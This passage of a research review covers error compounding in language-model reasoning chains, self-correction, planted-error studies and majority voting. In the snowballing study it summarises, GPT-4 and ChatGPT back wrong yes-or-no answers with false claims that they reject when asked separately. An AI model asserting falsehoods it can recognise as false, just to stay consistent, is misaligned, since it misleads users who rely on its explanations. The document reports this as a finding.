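"Faith and Fate" tested GPT-4, prompted with worked examples, and a version of GPT-3 trained on written steps. The tasks were long multiplication, logic puzzles, and a programming problem about choosing numbers from a list. Nearly all results from early steps were fully correct, but the share fell sharply towards zero in later steps. Propagation errors, in which a step is carried out correctly on a wrong earlier result, usually outnumbered local errors, in which the step itself goes wrong despite correct inputs.

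Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models could do single steps but failed to combine them. The counts don't really support this, because they depend on the shape of the graph. In the example about the shop's income, a slip in step 1 produces one local error and four propagation errors, even if the model does everything else perfectly. The counts do show that many of the wrong results came from correct steps applied to wrong numbers.

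Wrong steps did not always lead to wrong answers. When the models reached the correct product of a four-digit number and a two-digit one, 82.3% of their chains still contained at least one error. Dziri and colleagues suspect that the models had memorized common products.

### Defending a wrong answer

An early mistake can also lead a model to write falsehoods that it would otherwise reject. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is a prime number. GPT-4 wrongly answered no, and justified this by claiming that 13 × 745 = 9677. The product is 9685. In a separate conversation, GPT-4 recognized that 13 does not divide 9677.

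The study used 1,500 yes-or-no questions that are hard to answer in one forward pass. A third asked whether a number was prime, a third whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and a third whether a list of flights connected two cities. GPT-4 began with "Yes" or "No" about 96% of the time, and ChatGPT about 98%. GPT-4 answered only 17% of the questions correctly, and ChatGPT only 40%. Whenever either model was wrong, it went on to justify its answer.

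The researchers then extracted the false claims from these explanations and asked the same model about each one in a new conversation. GPT-4 rejected 87% of them and ChatGPT 67%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models produced the false claims to keep their text consistent with the answer they had already given, not because they lacked knowledge. These percentages may somewhat overstate how well the models can recognize their errors, because every claim was false and a model that tended to say "no" would also have scored well.

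In these responses, the early mistake was the answer itself. Adding "Let's think step by step" put the reasoning first and greatly raised accuracy. The models got every senator question right, at least 90% of the prime-number questions and at least 70% of the flight questions. But when GPT-4 still failed, its chain nearly always contained a false claim that the model could identify as false when asked about it separately. In one chain, ChatGPT listed a nonexistent flight from city E to city C, then chose it as the only flight that could lead to the destination.

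Reasoning models no longer have to answer "yes" or "no" in their first token, but they can still commit to a false claim in the middle of a chain, as ChatGPT did with the flight.

### The argument that errors compound

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, long the chief AI scientist at Meta, has used error accumulation as a general argument against LLMs. Suppose each token or step has a probability $e$ of taking the text off course. The chance that $n$ of them are all correct is then

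$$P(\text{no errors}) = (1-e)^n$$

If each step is 95% reliable, a 20-step chain has a $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%, chance of containing no errors. With 100 steps, the chance falls to 0.6%. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes a September 2025 slide in which LeCun calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

The algebra is right, so the dispute is about whether it describes real models. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three assumptions behind it:

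- The error rate is the same at every step.
- Errors are independent, so one mistake makes another neither more nor less likely.
- Errors are unrecoverable, so a chain that goes wrong stays wrong.

LeCun acknowledges that these are demanding. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he calls independence "a very strong assumption".

Even if all three hold, long chains are not impossible. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to ask how many steps a model can take before its chance of a perfect run drops to some level $s$. If $p = 1-e$ is the accuracy of one step, the answer is

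$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model with 95% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing about 14 steps without a mistake. At 99% accuracy the number rises to 69, and at 99.9% to about 693. Going from 99% to 99.9% therefore lets the model complete a chain ten times as long with the same chance of success, although it raises the score on a test of single steps by less than one percentage point.

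### What changes when a chain can recover

The assumption that matters most is the one about recovery. Suppose that a chain on the right track goes wrong with probability $e$ at each step, as before, but a chain that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability $r$. If $P_t$ is the chance of being on track after $t$ steps, then

$$P_{t+1} = (1-e)\,P_t + r\,(1-P_t), \qquad P_t \to \frac{r}{e+r}$$

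This is the same arithmetic as for a model that keeps reconsidering its answer. The chance of being on track no longer falls to zero but settles at a level that depends on how $r$ compares with $e$. With $e = 0.05$:

| Chance of recovery per step | On track after 20 steps | On track in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 41% | 17% |
| 0.05 | 56% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 80% |

In the last row, only 36% of chains reach step 20 without an error. Another 44% make at least one error but have recovered by then.

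Dziri and colleagues derived a limit of this form, but their recovery term covers only the chance that a wrong input happens to produce the right output, as when 277 pens still fill 22 bags. They argue that this is usually far rarer than an error, which puts the limit close to zero. Their conclusion doesn't cover a model that goes back and checks its work. LeCun's argument and the more hopeful one therefore differ mainly over the size of $r$, and Miranda proposes to settle the matter by testing which formula better fits real success rates.

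The percentages in the table are only an illustration, since nobody measured the values of $e$ and $r$ behind them. The calculation also leaves out several things that matter in a real chain:

- Recovery probably gets harder with time, because more and more results depend on the mistake.
- Some steps are harder than others, so the chance of going wrong changes along the chain.
- Each chain counts as simply right or wrong, although it may contain a mistake in a branch that hardly affects the answer.

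### Errors that come in clusters

The other two assumptions don't hold up well either. *The Deterministic Horizon* gave models puzzles in which they had to rearrange objects into a target order. GPT-4o solved 78% of the puzzles that needed at least 10 moves and 34% of those that needed at least 30. With a constant error rate, 78% at 10 moves would imply $0.78^3$, or about 47%, at 30. The lower actual figure is consistent with steps becoming less reliable as the chain grows, although the number of moves in the shortest solution is only a rough guide to how many steps a model writes.

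The same study found that models made a mistake on 3.1% of steps that followed a correct step and on 8.9% of steps that followed a wrong one. Errors are therefore not independent, but these figures alone don't prove that one error causes the next, because a model will also make more mistakes throughout a puzzle that is hard for it.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that the independent-error formula fits badly. They ran about 200,000 prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using repetitive tasks such as reversing a list or adding long numbers. In their account, tiny inaccuracies in the model's attention to earlier tokens add up as the input grows, and the model writes a wrong token once their sum crosses a threshold.

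Their formula has two adjustable numbers. One, $r$, is a noise rate (not the recovery probability above), and the other, $q$, is roughly the number of wrong directions in which an output can go. When $q = 2$, it simplifies to

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - e^{-1/(r c^2)}$$

where $c$ is the length of the task and $e$ is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The table compares this formula, with $r = 0.0001$, to a constant error rate that gives the same accuracy at length 100.

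| Length | Threshold formula | Constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |

Under the threshold formula, accuracy is almost perfect on short tasks and then drops quickly as tasks get longer. The formula fitted most of the eight tasks well but failed completely in one case. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that accuracy on repetitive tasks eventually falls faster than a constant error rate would predict, and attributed this to links between errors at different positions.

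Some departures from the simple formula favor the model. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, point out that most tokens hardly matter. If a model writes "so" where "therefore" would be better, nothing follows from it. They divide the text into $k$ key tokens and $n-k$ others:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

If each of 1,000 tokens has a 1% risk of error, the chance that the whole text is correct is 0.004%. If only 90 of them carry that risk and the rest are practically safe, the chance is 40%. The estimate that about 9% of tokens are key comes from research on ordinary text, and the share may be much higher in a mathematical chain, where every digit matters. Arbuzov and colleagues have not fitted their formula to data.

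### Mistakes that make new mistakes likelier

Sinha and colleagues planted errors to find out whether they cause further errors. They gave models a list that assigned numbers to many common words. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. When they had to give each total directly, even the best of these models, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors by turn 15.

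The researchers then edited the conversation history to make a chosen share of the model's earlier totals wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so only new errors lowered the score.

Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong totals rose. Conversation length couldn't explain this, because it stayed the same. Length also had an effect, since even with a perfect record the smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at the start. Models with more than 200 billion parameters largely overcame that problem, but they still made more mistakes when the record contained mistakes.

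Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They attribute it to a model's tendency to produce the most likely continuation of its text, since a record full of wrong totals makes another wrong total more likely. Worked examples in a prompt rely on the same tendency, and a long list of wrong totals acts like a set of incorrect worked examples.

In the pens problem, propagation means that a valid subtraction turns 266 into 166. Self-conditioning would mean that writing 266 also makes the model more likely to get the subtraction wrong. Both can happen in the same chain, which is then harder to repair because correcting the first mistake no longer corrects the rest.

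By contrast, reasoning models (Qwen3 with thinking turned on) were about as accurate at turn 100 whether all the earlier totals were wrong or none were. Prompted CoT did not prevent earlier errors from reducing accuracy, and asking models to check their own answers didn't completely solve the problem. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the reasoning models' results. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce a correct result instead of a likely continuation. The software also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasons afresh at each turn.

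Some evidence supports the second reason. The models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier totals, and removing the earlier conversation also helped models without thinking. If a model doesn't use its earlier totals, the dependency graph has no arrows from them to carry their errors forward.

That protection may not extend to a mistake within a single chain. Sinha and colleagues planted their errors in earlier turns, where the model could ignore them and start again. A chain of thought usually has to build on its own earlier steps. DeepSeek-R1, for example, overlooked a link and then searched everywhere else. Models with thinking can still complete very long calculations in one turn. GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent and never corrected, GPT-5's result would require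 an error rate of about one in 10,000 per number. The test can't distinguish whether GPT-5 was that reliable or made more errors and corrected them.

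## Do models notice and repair a wrong step?

Reasoning models often notice and repair a wrong step, at least when researchers have planted it in a problem the model can solve. Models without reasoning training do so less often, and small ones frequently continue from the error. Repair is also less likely when the problem is hard for the model or when the wrong text looks like a finished solution. Nearly all of this evidence comes from planted errors, and there is some reason to think models catch fewer of their own mistakes.

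### Asking a model to check its answer

Early research on self-correction mostly had models check their work after answering. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer, and use the review to answer again, without telling them whether the first answer was right.

| Model | Questions | First answer | After one review | After two |
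|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

When asked to review its answer to a math problem, GPT-3.5 usually kept it. When it changed an answer, it more often replaced a right one with a wrong one than the reverse. The wrong options in CommonsenseQA tend to be somewhat relevant to the question, so the request to review may have pushed the model towards another option. GPT-4-Turbo's score on GSM8K still fell from 91.5% to 88.0% when the request was neutral and told the model that its answer could be correct or incorrect.

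Earlier studies had reported gains from this kind of review, but they used the answer key to decide when to stop. With the key used this way, GPT-3.5 rose to 84.3% on GSM8K and GPT-4 to 97.5%. Correct answers are never revised under this procedure, so the score can only go up.

### Finding a mistake and fixing it

A failed review could mean that the model can't find the mistake or that it can't fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested the two abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 chains that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five tasks and recorded the first wrong step in each, if there was one. For four of the tasks, at least three people read every chain, and they agreed almost perfectly. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, identified the first wrong step, or correctly reported that there was none, only 52.9%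 of the time.

To test whether PaLM 2 could fix its mistakes, the researchers gave the program running it the location of each mistake. The program deleted the wrong step and everything after it, then had the model write a different step and continue from there. This repaired 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with 5% to 22% when the program restarted from a randomly chosen step. Knowing the location therefore roughly doubled the gain or better on most tasks. But most wrong answers stayed wrong even with the exact location, so the paper's claim that models "can correct" errors is somewhat overstated.

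Models have since become much better at finding mistakes. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) reports these scores on the same five tasks. The two versions of Qwen3-30B are the same size, but only the "Thinking" version writes a long chain of thought before answering.

| Task | GPT-4 | Qwen3-30B Instruct | Qwen3-30B Thinking | o3 |
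|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multistep arithmetic | 44.0% | 76.0% | 76.4% | 91.0% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 62.3% | 82.9% | 83.8% | 92.0% |
| Logical deduction | 40.7% | 57.2% | 76.8% | 82.7% |
| Sorting words | 35.0% | 2.8% | 50.8% | 64.3% |
| Completing sequences of brackets | 17.1% | 15.2% | 38.1% | 88.7% |

Reasoning doesn't account for all the progress, since the two Qwen models did equally well on arithmetic and on shuffled objects. The comparison is also slightly unfair to GPT-4, because its scores match those Tyen and colleagues got when it had to name the wrong step immediately. When GPT-4 instead wrote out its reasoning about each step, it scored 90.7% on shuffled objects, almost the same as o3. The same prompt made little difference on arithmetic, where it scored 41.0%, and cut its score on logical deduction to 10.3%, perhaps because a model that examines every step at length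 is more likely to reject a correct one.

High scores on these five tasks may not carry over to other kinds of mistakes. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models had trouble locating the first error in a student's solution, even when given a correct solution to the problem.

### The user's mistake and the model's own

Finding a mistake in a finished text is different from noticing one while writing. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) put the same mistake in two places. In one version, the user asked for 1 + 1 and added that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asked the question, and the model's reply already contained that wrong answer. In this example, the model explained the mistake to the user but did not correct it in its own reply.

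Tsui measures the difference as

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}$$

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's mistake but 28% of the time after its own, its blind spot is 65%, the relative drop in accuracy. On questions ranging from trivial sums to competition problems, the blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

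The models were clearly able to correct many of these mistakes, because they did so when the mistakes appeared in a user's message. It is less clear that they failed to correct the mistakes in their own replies because they had written them. A user's message calls for a new reply, whereas a model whose reply already contains an answer can just stop. Tsui acknowledges that the test can't separate these two explanations.

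### Three things that can happen to a planted error

Jia and Mu, who changed one step in a correct chain and had the model continue from there, distinguish three outcomes:

- In a silent bypass, the model ignores the wrong step and reaches the right answer anyway.
- In self-correction, it points out the error and repairs it.
- In error propagation, it follows the wrong step to a wrong answer.

Some changes altered a number or an operation. Others added a false claim, such as a confident statement that a wrong option is correct. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 9B on only the questions it had originally answered correctly.

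| Questions | Original accuracy | Silent bypass | Self-correction | Error propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

Errors led to wrong answers more often on questions that were harder for Gemma. The GSM8K chains had altered numbers and the others had false claims, so the kind of error could have explained the difference. Jia and Mu therefore also tested false claims on GSM8K, where 6.5% led to a wrong answer, and altered numbers on a hard arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard, where 64.5% did. Even within MMLU, where every question has four options, the rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts. This fits the earlier finding by Lanham and colleagues that models depend less on their chains when a task is easy for them.

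The boundary between silent bypass and self-correction is much less certain, because a language model sorted the outcomes and its labels depended heavily on the prompt. Across four versions of the prompt, the share of silent bypass among chains that ended correctly ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. Two people also labeled 500 chains and agreed with each other 97.4% of the time, but their combined labels matched the published three-way labels only 76.0% of the time. In most of the disagreements, they saw a silent bypass in a chain that had been labeled self-correction. Gemma therefore probably repaired fewer errors openly than the table suggests.

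The figures for error propagation are more reliable, except on BIG-Bench Hard, where the scoring program sometimes failed to recognize a right answer and the chain was then counted as a propagated error. In a random sample, the two people found a propagation rate of 24% there, compared with 44% according to the labels. Their rates for MMLU and GSM8K were 15% and 0%, so the order of the three benchmarks stayed the same, but the gap between BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU shrank.

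### Small models follow, large ones recover

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models the first part of a solution to a GSM8K problem and had them finish it. In one test, the partial solution contained a wrong calculation. The table shows how often seven of the models still reached the right answer, with 100 problems per model.

| Model | Correct start | Start with an arithmetic error |
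|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |

The two smallest models lost 56 to 58 percentage points, while the largest lost few or none. In one problem, the partial solution gave 42 + 14 as 54 instead of 56. GPT-4o mini halved the 54 without comment and answered 27. In another, the partial solution gave $40 − $7 as $89. Gemini 3 Flash called this a typo, worked out $33, and got the right total. Mistral Large wrote that it would correct any mistakes, then recalculated everything without identifying the wrong number. This outcome is hard to classify as either silent bypass or self-correction.

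Other changes did less damage. Leaving out steps lowered the models' scores by about 2 points on average, and adding irrelevant steps lowered them by less than 1. Changing the units partway through, for example from minutes to seconds, lowered scores by about 9 points, but a unit change isn't really an error, and some of the questions didn't specify a unit for the answer.

*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used partial solutions written by the models themselves, whereas those in *Fragile Thoughts* came from the dataset. Each of seven models wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, a separate model (Llama 3.1 405B) planted an error in them, and the original model continued as if it had written the error itself. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B had to calculate overtime pay at 1.2 times the normal rate, but the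 planted text used 1.5. The model continued with the wrong rate for a sentence, then wrote that the problem gives 1.2 and recalculated.

Large models repaired wrong steps fairly often, but small models rarely did. On GSM8K, planted errors cut accuracy from 96.4% to 43.1% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 90.8% to 12.1% for Gemma 2 27B. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell only from 96.4% to 89.3%.

Gemma's result is hard to reconcile with the 3.9% rate of error propagation that Jia and Mu found for a smaller version of the same model on the same problems. The choice of errors may explain some of the discrepancy. An altered number does no harm if no later step uses it, and Silver's group planted all its errors near the beginning, where more of the later steps tend to depend on them. Neither study resolves the discrepancy, so 3.9% is an unreliable estimate of how often errors propagate when small models solve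 easy math problems.

### Why two studies of reasoning models seem to disagree

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, conclude that researchers have overestimated self-correction. They tested Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's chains, on AIME problems. They took a correct solution that the model had written, removed the final answer, and put the rest at the start of a new chain. In a second version, they also changed the result by 1 or 10. One altered geometry solution correctly reached 100 and 13 but then gave their sum as 103 instead of 113. The model continued from the word "Alternatively".

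| Model | After the correct version | After the altered version |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.8% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% |

Von Recum and colleagues found that reasoning models nearly always recover when their chain of thought is disrupted. They took correct chains from nine open models and tested seven interventions at five points between 10% and 90% of the way through. Two interventions kept the reasoning correct: adding a correct step by another model and paraphrasing the chain so far. Two added noise, either random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The other three inserted a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, or the start of a chain about something else. Each model then continued its own chain eight times. Most models recovered from all seven interventions on almost every problem, though less reliably when the intervention came early.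 The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst. Two of the strongest recovered more than 99% of the time even after five wrong steps in a row, with a chance to reason after each.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B took part in both studies, so the size of the model can't be the whole explanation. The setups differ in several other ways:

| | *Lost at the Beginning* | *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust?* |
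|---|---|---|
| Math problems | AIME problems that the model had solved at least once | competition problems that all nine models had solved |
| Planted text | a nearly complete solution with a wrong result | one wrong step, or other interference |
| Position | the very start | 10% to 90% of the way through |
| Score | average accuracy | share of problems with at least five of eight continuations right |

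The completeness of the planted text probably matters most. After a single wrong step, the model still has most of the problem to solve, and its later work can expose the mistake. After a full solution with one wrong sum at the end, only checking remains, and the 7B model did little of it. It wrote about another 1,120 tokens after the altered version and 945 after the correct one. Qwen3-8B wrote about 8,000 tokens in both cases and recovered more often, but it also failed to keep the right answer 29% of the time when the planted solution was correct.

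The baseline in this experiment is also unusually high, because the correct version gave the model the answer. Some of the fall from 94.8% to 28.5% may therefore come from losing that help. A third condition with no planted solution would have shown how much.

Another experiment by Liao and colleagues supports this reading. They collected 53 hard competition problems, each with an unfinished first step that had led two models to a wrong answer. One step, for example, subtracted a length instead of adding it. With such a step at the start of their chains, seven of eight open reasoning models scored 3.7 to 11.4 points lower than with the question alone, or about two to six problems. The largest, Qwen3-235B, was unaffected. The problems were at least as hard as those in the earlier experiment, but an unfinished wrong step lowered scores far less than a finished wrong solution. However, the models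 had less accuracy to lose, since even the best scored only 47.2%.

Difficulty also matters, because a model that solves a problem only some of the time may fail for reasons unrelated to the planted error. Von Recum's group kept only problems that all nine models had solved, to make sure the models had the knowledge needed to recover. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of an intervention, but it provides little evidence about problems near the limit of a model's ability.

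Scoring by majority also raises high success rates and lowers low ones. If each continuation has an 80% chance of being right, at least five of eight will be right about 94% of the time. At 30% per continuation, that falls to about 6%, so scoring alone can't explain why one study's figures are low and the other's are high.

The studies suggest that a reasoning model usually recovers from a local error on a problem within its ability, and is much more likely to be misled by a complete but wrong argument. They measure only whether the model has recovered by the end, so they don't give the chance of recovery at each step, which the formula for long chains requires.

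Liao and colleagues also studied first steps that models wrote themselves. When a model's first step, read alone, led to a wrong answer, the full chain was about 40 points less likely to end correctly. This test counts an unfinished step as wrong even if it contains no mistake, so the 40-point gap doesn't measure how much harm early errors do. The link can still help discard weak chains early, as discussed in the next section.

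### The price of recovering

Even when a model reaches the right answer, it may have done a lot of extra reasoning to get there. In a comparison of nine models by von Recum and colleagues, a planted wrong step made the chain 9% to 32% longer for eight models and almost five times as long for the other, Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Irrelevant text usually lengthened the chain more than a wrong step did. A Wikipedia paragraph made chains 53% longer in the least affected model and 665% longer in the smallest model.

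The researchers also had one model continue another's chain after an intervention. QwQ-32B recovered on 97% to 99% of the problems, regardless of which model had started the chain. The 1.5-billion-parameter model recovered on only 65% to 67%, even when QwQ-32B had written the start. Recovery seems to depend far more on the model making the repair than on the quality of the earlier reasoning.

### What "wait" does

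Recovery often starts with a phrase such as "wait" or "let me check". When a paragraph about slavery and the Civil War interrupted one model's work on a two-digit number, the model wrote "Wait, hold on", noted that the text had nothing to do with the problem, and returned to the number. The same model also wrote "Wait" after a correct step by another model, then checked the step and accepted it. The phrase marks the start of a check and doesn't show that the model has found an error.

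In undisturbed chains, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. The share rose sharply after most interventions and returned to normal within about five sentences. Paraphrasing instead lowered it to about 8%. The paraphrased text sounded more confident, and the models continued in the same style. Early paraphrases also made most models' chains about 60% shorter. Although the paraphrases preserved the meaning, they lowered accuracy more consistently than any other intervention.

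This suggests that doubt may help models recover. But a paraphrase replaced the whole chain up to that point, while the other interventions changed only one step, so the loss of doubt may not be the only cause. And chains that ended correctly contained only slightly more doubt than those that failed.

Adding the word is a more direct test. In Tsui's experiment, appending "Wait" after the mistake reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, without any training. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The same word raised recovery from a planted wrong step by less than 1 point in the reasoning models that von Recum's group tested on logic problems. Those models already recovered from nearly all of these errors and often wrote "wait" themselves. The word helped much more after the start of an unrelated chain, raising recovery by as much as 20.5 points when the unrelated text came early.

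Tsui traces the difference to training data. In typical datasets for training chat models, the median example contains no such words. In two large datasets of chains of thought written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. A model trained on few examples of self-interruption is unlikely to interrupt itself, even if it could complete a correction once started.

Every reply in Tsui's test contained an error, so the results can't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer. Huang and colleagues found that asking models to review their answers made them abandon right ones often enough to lower accuracy, and "Wait" may carry the same risk.

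### Learning from mistakes

People usually delete their mistakes before they publish a text, so training text contains few examples of an error followed by its correction. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether adding such examples would help. They trained small models from scratch on program-generated math word problems with simple arithmetic, so the only real difficulty was working out the quantities in the right order. The most common mistake was to start on a quantity before calculating the values it depends on.

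The researchers first examined models trained only on correct solutions. Just after a model named the wrong quantity, a simple classifier could detect from the model's internal state, about 60% of the time, that the quantity wasn't ready to be computed. The model continued anyway. The researchers call this state "regret", but the term refers only to what the classifier could detect.

They then used a detector based on this signal to make the model try again from the end of the previous sentence. On the hardest problems in one set, this raised accuracy only from 78% to 80%. Detecting an error doesn't supply the correct step, so the model has to find it by chance and may well repeat the same wrong one.

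Training on corrections worked much better. The program inserted wrong starts into the solutions, each followed by a marker meaning "go back" and then the correct step. Models trained on these solutions reached about 95% accuracy on the same problems. Even when up to half the steps in the training solutions had an error inserted, the models mostly wrote correct solutions. With errors inserted at a rate of 20%, they went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. The comparison was strict because the total amount of training text stayed the same, so these models saw fewer problems.

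Ye and colleagues tried to add this skill to a model already trained on error-free solutions. Training only a small number of its parameters on corrections brought no significant improvement. Training all of them worked, but took as much computation as training on corrections from the start. Tsui, by contrast, cut the blind spot by 76% with a similarly light adjustment and only 5,306 examples. Tsui's model had already been trained on a huge variety of text, probably including many corrections, whereas the earlier training data for Ye's models contained none.

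Reinforcement learning can teach models to repair wrong steps without anyone writing corrections, because a chain of thought that recovers from an error earns the same reward as one that was right throughout. Silver and colleagues suggest that this training amplifies an existing ability, since models without reasoning training also wrote phrases such as "Wait a minute" and repaired some errors. After an error was planted in its own text, the reasoning model QwQ 32B Preview got 66.4% of GSM8K problems right, compared with 12.1% for the similarly sized Gemma 2 27B. But QwQ's score dropped to 24.0% when another model had written the start of the solution. Its checking seems to have depended on the style of the text it was continuing, which fits the effect of paraphrasing. DeepSeek-R1 recovered almost equally well from errors in its own text and in another model's.

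Jia and Mu also found much less error propagation in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B than in Llama 3.1 8B (2.7% versus 62.8% on MMLU). This difference may overstate the benefit of reasoning training, because Jia and Mu changed steps in the solution that the DeepSeek model writes after its long reasoning. If that reasoning was still in the text, the model could have taken the right answer from it.

### Planted errors and a model's own

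A planted error often interrupts a model that was on its way to the right answer. Some of these studies used only problems the model had solved. The errors often came from another model or a simple rule, so they may be easier for the model to notice than its own mistakes, as Silver and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest planting wrong continuations that the model is likely to produce.

Chen, Hu and Hong (2025), in *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, could tell correct steps from incorrect ones with up to 85% accuracy by reading parts of a model's attention mechanism. For the math problems, the correct steps came from the dataset and GPT-4o wrote the incorrect ones, so that accuracy may partly reflect a difference in writing style.

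A model's own errors come from at least two sources. Sampling may produce a wrong token by chance where the model would usually write the right one. A planted digit imitates this kind of error fairly well. Other errors come from a misunderstanding, and the same model will tend to accept them when it rechecks its work. An earlier part of *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found that many mistakes on the generated word problems were systematic, and that some could be detected in the model's internal state before it wrote the first step of its solution.

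Tsui took real errors that models had made and left uncorrected, then presented each one to the same model as if a user had made it. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This sample leaves out errors that a model had already repaired while writing, so it doesn't give the overall rate of self-correction. But it suggests that a model rechecking its own finished chain will rarely catch the errors that remain.

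## How can an answer be made less dependent on a single chain?

The simplest way is to have the model solve the problem several times and take the most common answer. A developer can also have the model explore several partial solutions, have a second model score each step, or run the calculations as a computer program. Repeated attempts help most when a model's mistakes vary from one attempt to the next. If the model makes the same mistake nearly every time, repeated attempts only make the wrong answer look more certain.

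According to the argument that errors compound, a chain of $n$ steps, each with error rate $e$, has only a $(1-e)^n$ chance of being right. Each method weakens a different part of this argument.

### Taking a vote

Voting removes the assumption that everything depends on one chain. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled $m$ chains for the same question, took the final answer $a_i$ from each, and returned the most common one:

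$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 for each chain that ends in answer $a$ and 0 for the others. The vote estimates which answer is most probable across all the chains the model might write.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and five independent chains are each right 60% of the time. The majority is right if at least three chains are:

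$$10 \times 0.6^3 \times 0.4^2 + 5 \times 0.6^4 \times 0.4 + 0.6^5 \approx 0.68$$

If each chain is right only 40% of the time, the same calculation gives 32%. With 25 chains the figures become 85% and 15%, so voting strengthens whichever answer the model already favors.

With more than two possible answers, the right one can win without a majority. If 40% of chains end in the correct answer, 22, and the rest are spread over 20, 21, 23 and other numbers, 22 usually wins. This may be partly why voting helped so much on math problems. With 40 chains per question, PaLM's score rose from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, but only from 79.0% to 80.7% on CommonsenseQA, where each question has only a few possible wrong answers.

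Wang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to chains to which the model assigned a higher probability. This scored 74.1% on GSM8K, no better than a plain vote, because the model assigned similar probabilities to nearly all its chains. Voting also requires answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or options, so it doesn't apply directly to essays.

### When the chains share a mistake

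If all five chains always give the same answer, the vote is right 60% of the time, exactly as often as one chain. For cases in between, Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, gives a formula for how many independent chains $N$ correlated ones are worth:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of two chains. At $\rho = 0.3$, eight chains are equivalent to 2.6 independent ones, and adding more chains cannot raise this above 3.3.

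Chains often share errors because some questions are harder for the model than others. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) sampled 64 chains for each GPQA Diamond question from two small models without reasoning training. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama 3 8B. Yet average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

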